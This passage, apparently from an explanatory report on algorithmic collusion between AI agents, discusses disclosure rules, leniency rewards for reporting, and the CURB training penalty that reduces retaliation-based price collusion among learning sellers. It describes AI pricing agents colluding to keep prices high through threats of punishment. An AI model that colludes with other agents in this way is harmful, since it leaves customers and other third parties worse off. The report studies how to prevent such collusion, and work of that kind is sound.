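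A rule can hide some information and leave the rest visible. In a case about container shipping, the European Commission made companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future price increases. Such a rule removes a way to signal intentions but still lets customers see current prices. Hiding all information about what other agents are doing would do serious harm in tasks like the shared computing budget, where teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved almost nothing.

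Idowu and colleagues also propose leniency for the first agent that reports collusion, as competition authorities already offer firms. A reward for reporting raises the temptation payoff. In the three-party example, a reward of 2 would raise it from 3 to 5 and the critical discount factor from 1/2 to 3/4. But if δ is 0.99, the reward would have to exceed 98 to make reporting worthwhile. Rewards for fast, patient agents therefore have to be comparable to the value of the whole future relationship.

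A measure may also have no visible effect until conditions cross a threshold. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model of players in a social network. As conditions in the model gradually change, the number of players who can sustain cooperation drops suddenly from all to none. If harmful and helpful agreements have similar thresholds, they could disappear together.

### Penalising retaliation

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, September 2026) tries to remove the threats that sustain collusion without changing how long agents stay or whom they meet. The paper calls an outcome collusive if threats of punishment sustain it and it leaves a third party worse off than the one-round equilibrium would. By this definition, the two agents that cost the customer 3 are colluding, but the agents that use threats to keep the quality of a service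 at 7 are not, because the public would otherwise get 0.

The CURB method measures how much an agent's behaviour depends on whether its rival cooperated or cheated. An agent that charges the high price 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 10 per cent after cheating scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, CURB multiplies this score by a chosen penalty strength and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. It also adds artificial experiences in which the agent cheats and nobody punishes it.

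In a simulated market with two Q-learning sellers, CURB reduced the average profit index from 0.88 to about 0.003. The artificial experiences alone had little effect. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and one reason is that two sellers who charge the monopoly price whatever the other does never retaliate, so they are not penalized. With three sellers, a stronger penalty brought profits close to the competitive level. CURB also reduced collusion between sellers that used neural networks.

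Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two agents and a strong enough penalty, learning can't settle on an outcome that depends on punishment. The proof doesn't guarantee competitive prices or cover high prices that arise without threats. A language model that sets prices from a prompt, without learning from rewards in the market, would need a different method. Because CURB changes a seller's own software and removes most of the seller's extra profit, a regulator would probably have to require it and check that sellers used it.

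The penalty could also damage useful cooperation. A purchasing agent that leaves a supplier after bad work is responding to a breach, and if training discouraged that response, the supplier would have less reason to do good work. A seller that follows a rival's price cut, as competing sellers often do, could incur the penalty too.

Sivachandran and Paleja reply that the designer chooses which actions count as cheating, so the designer can choose to target only coordination that harms third parties. This is feasible in a pricing market, where the designer knows that buyers lose from high prices. For an unfamiliar agreement between agents, the designer would first have to find out whom it affects and whether they gain or lose.
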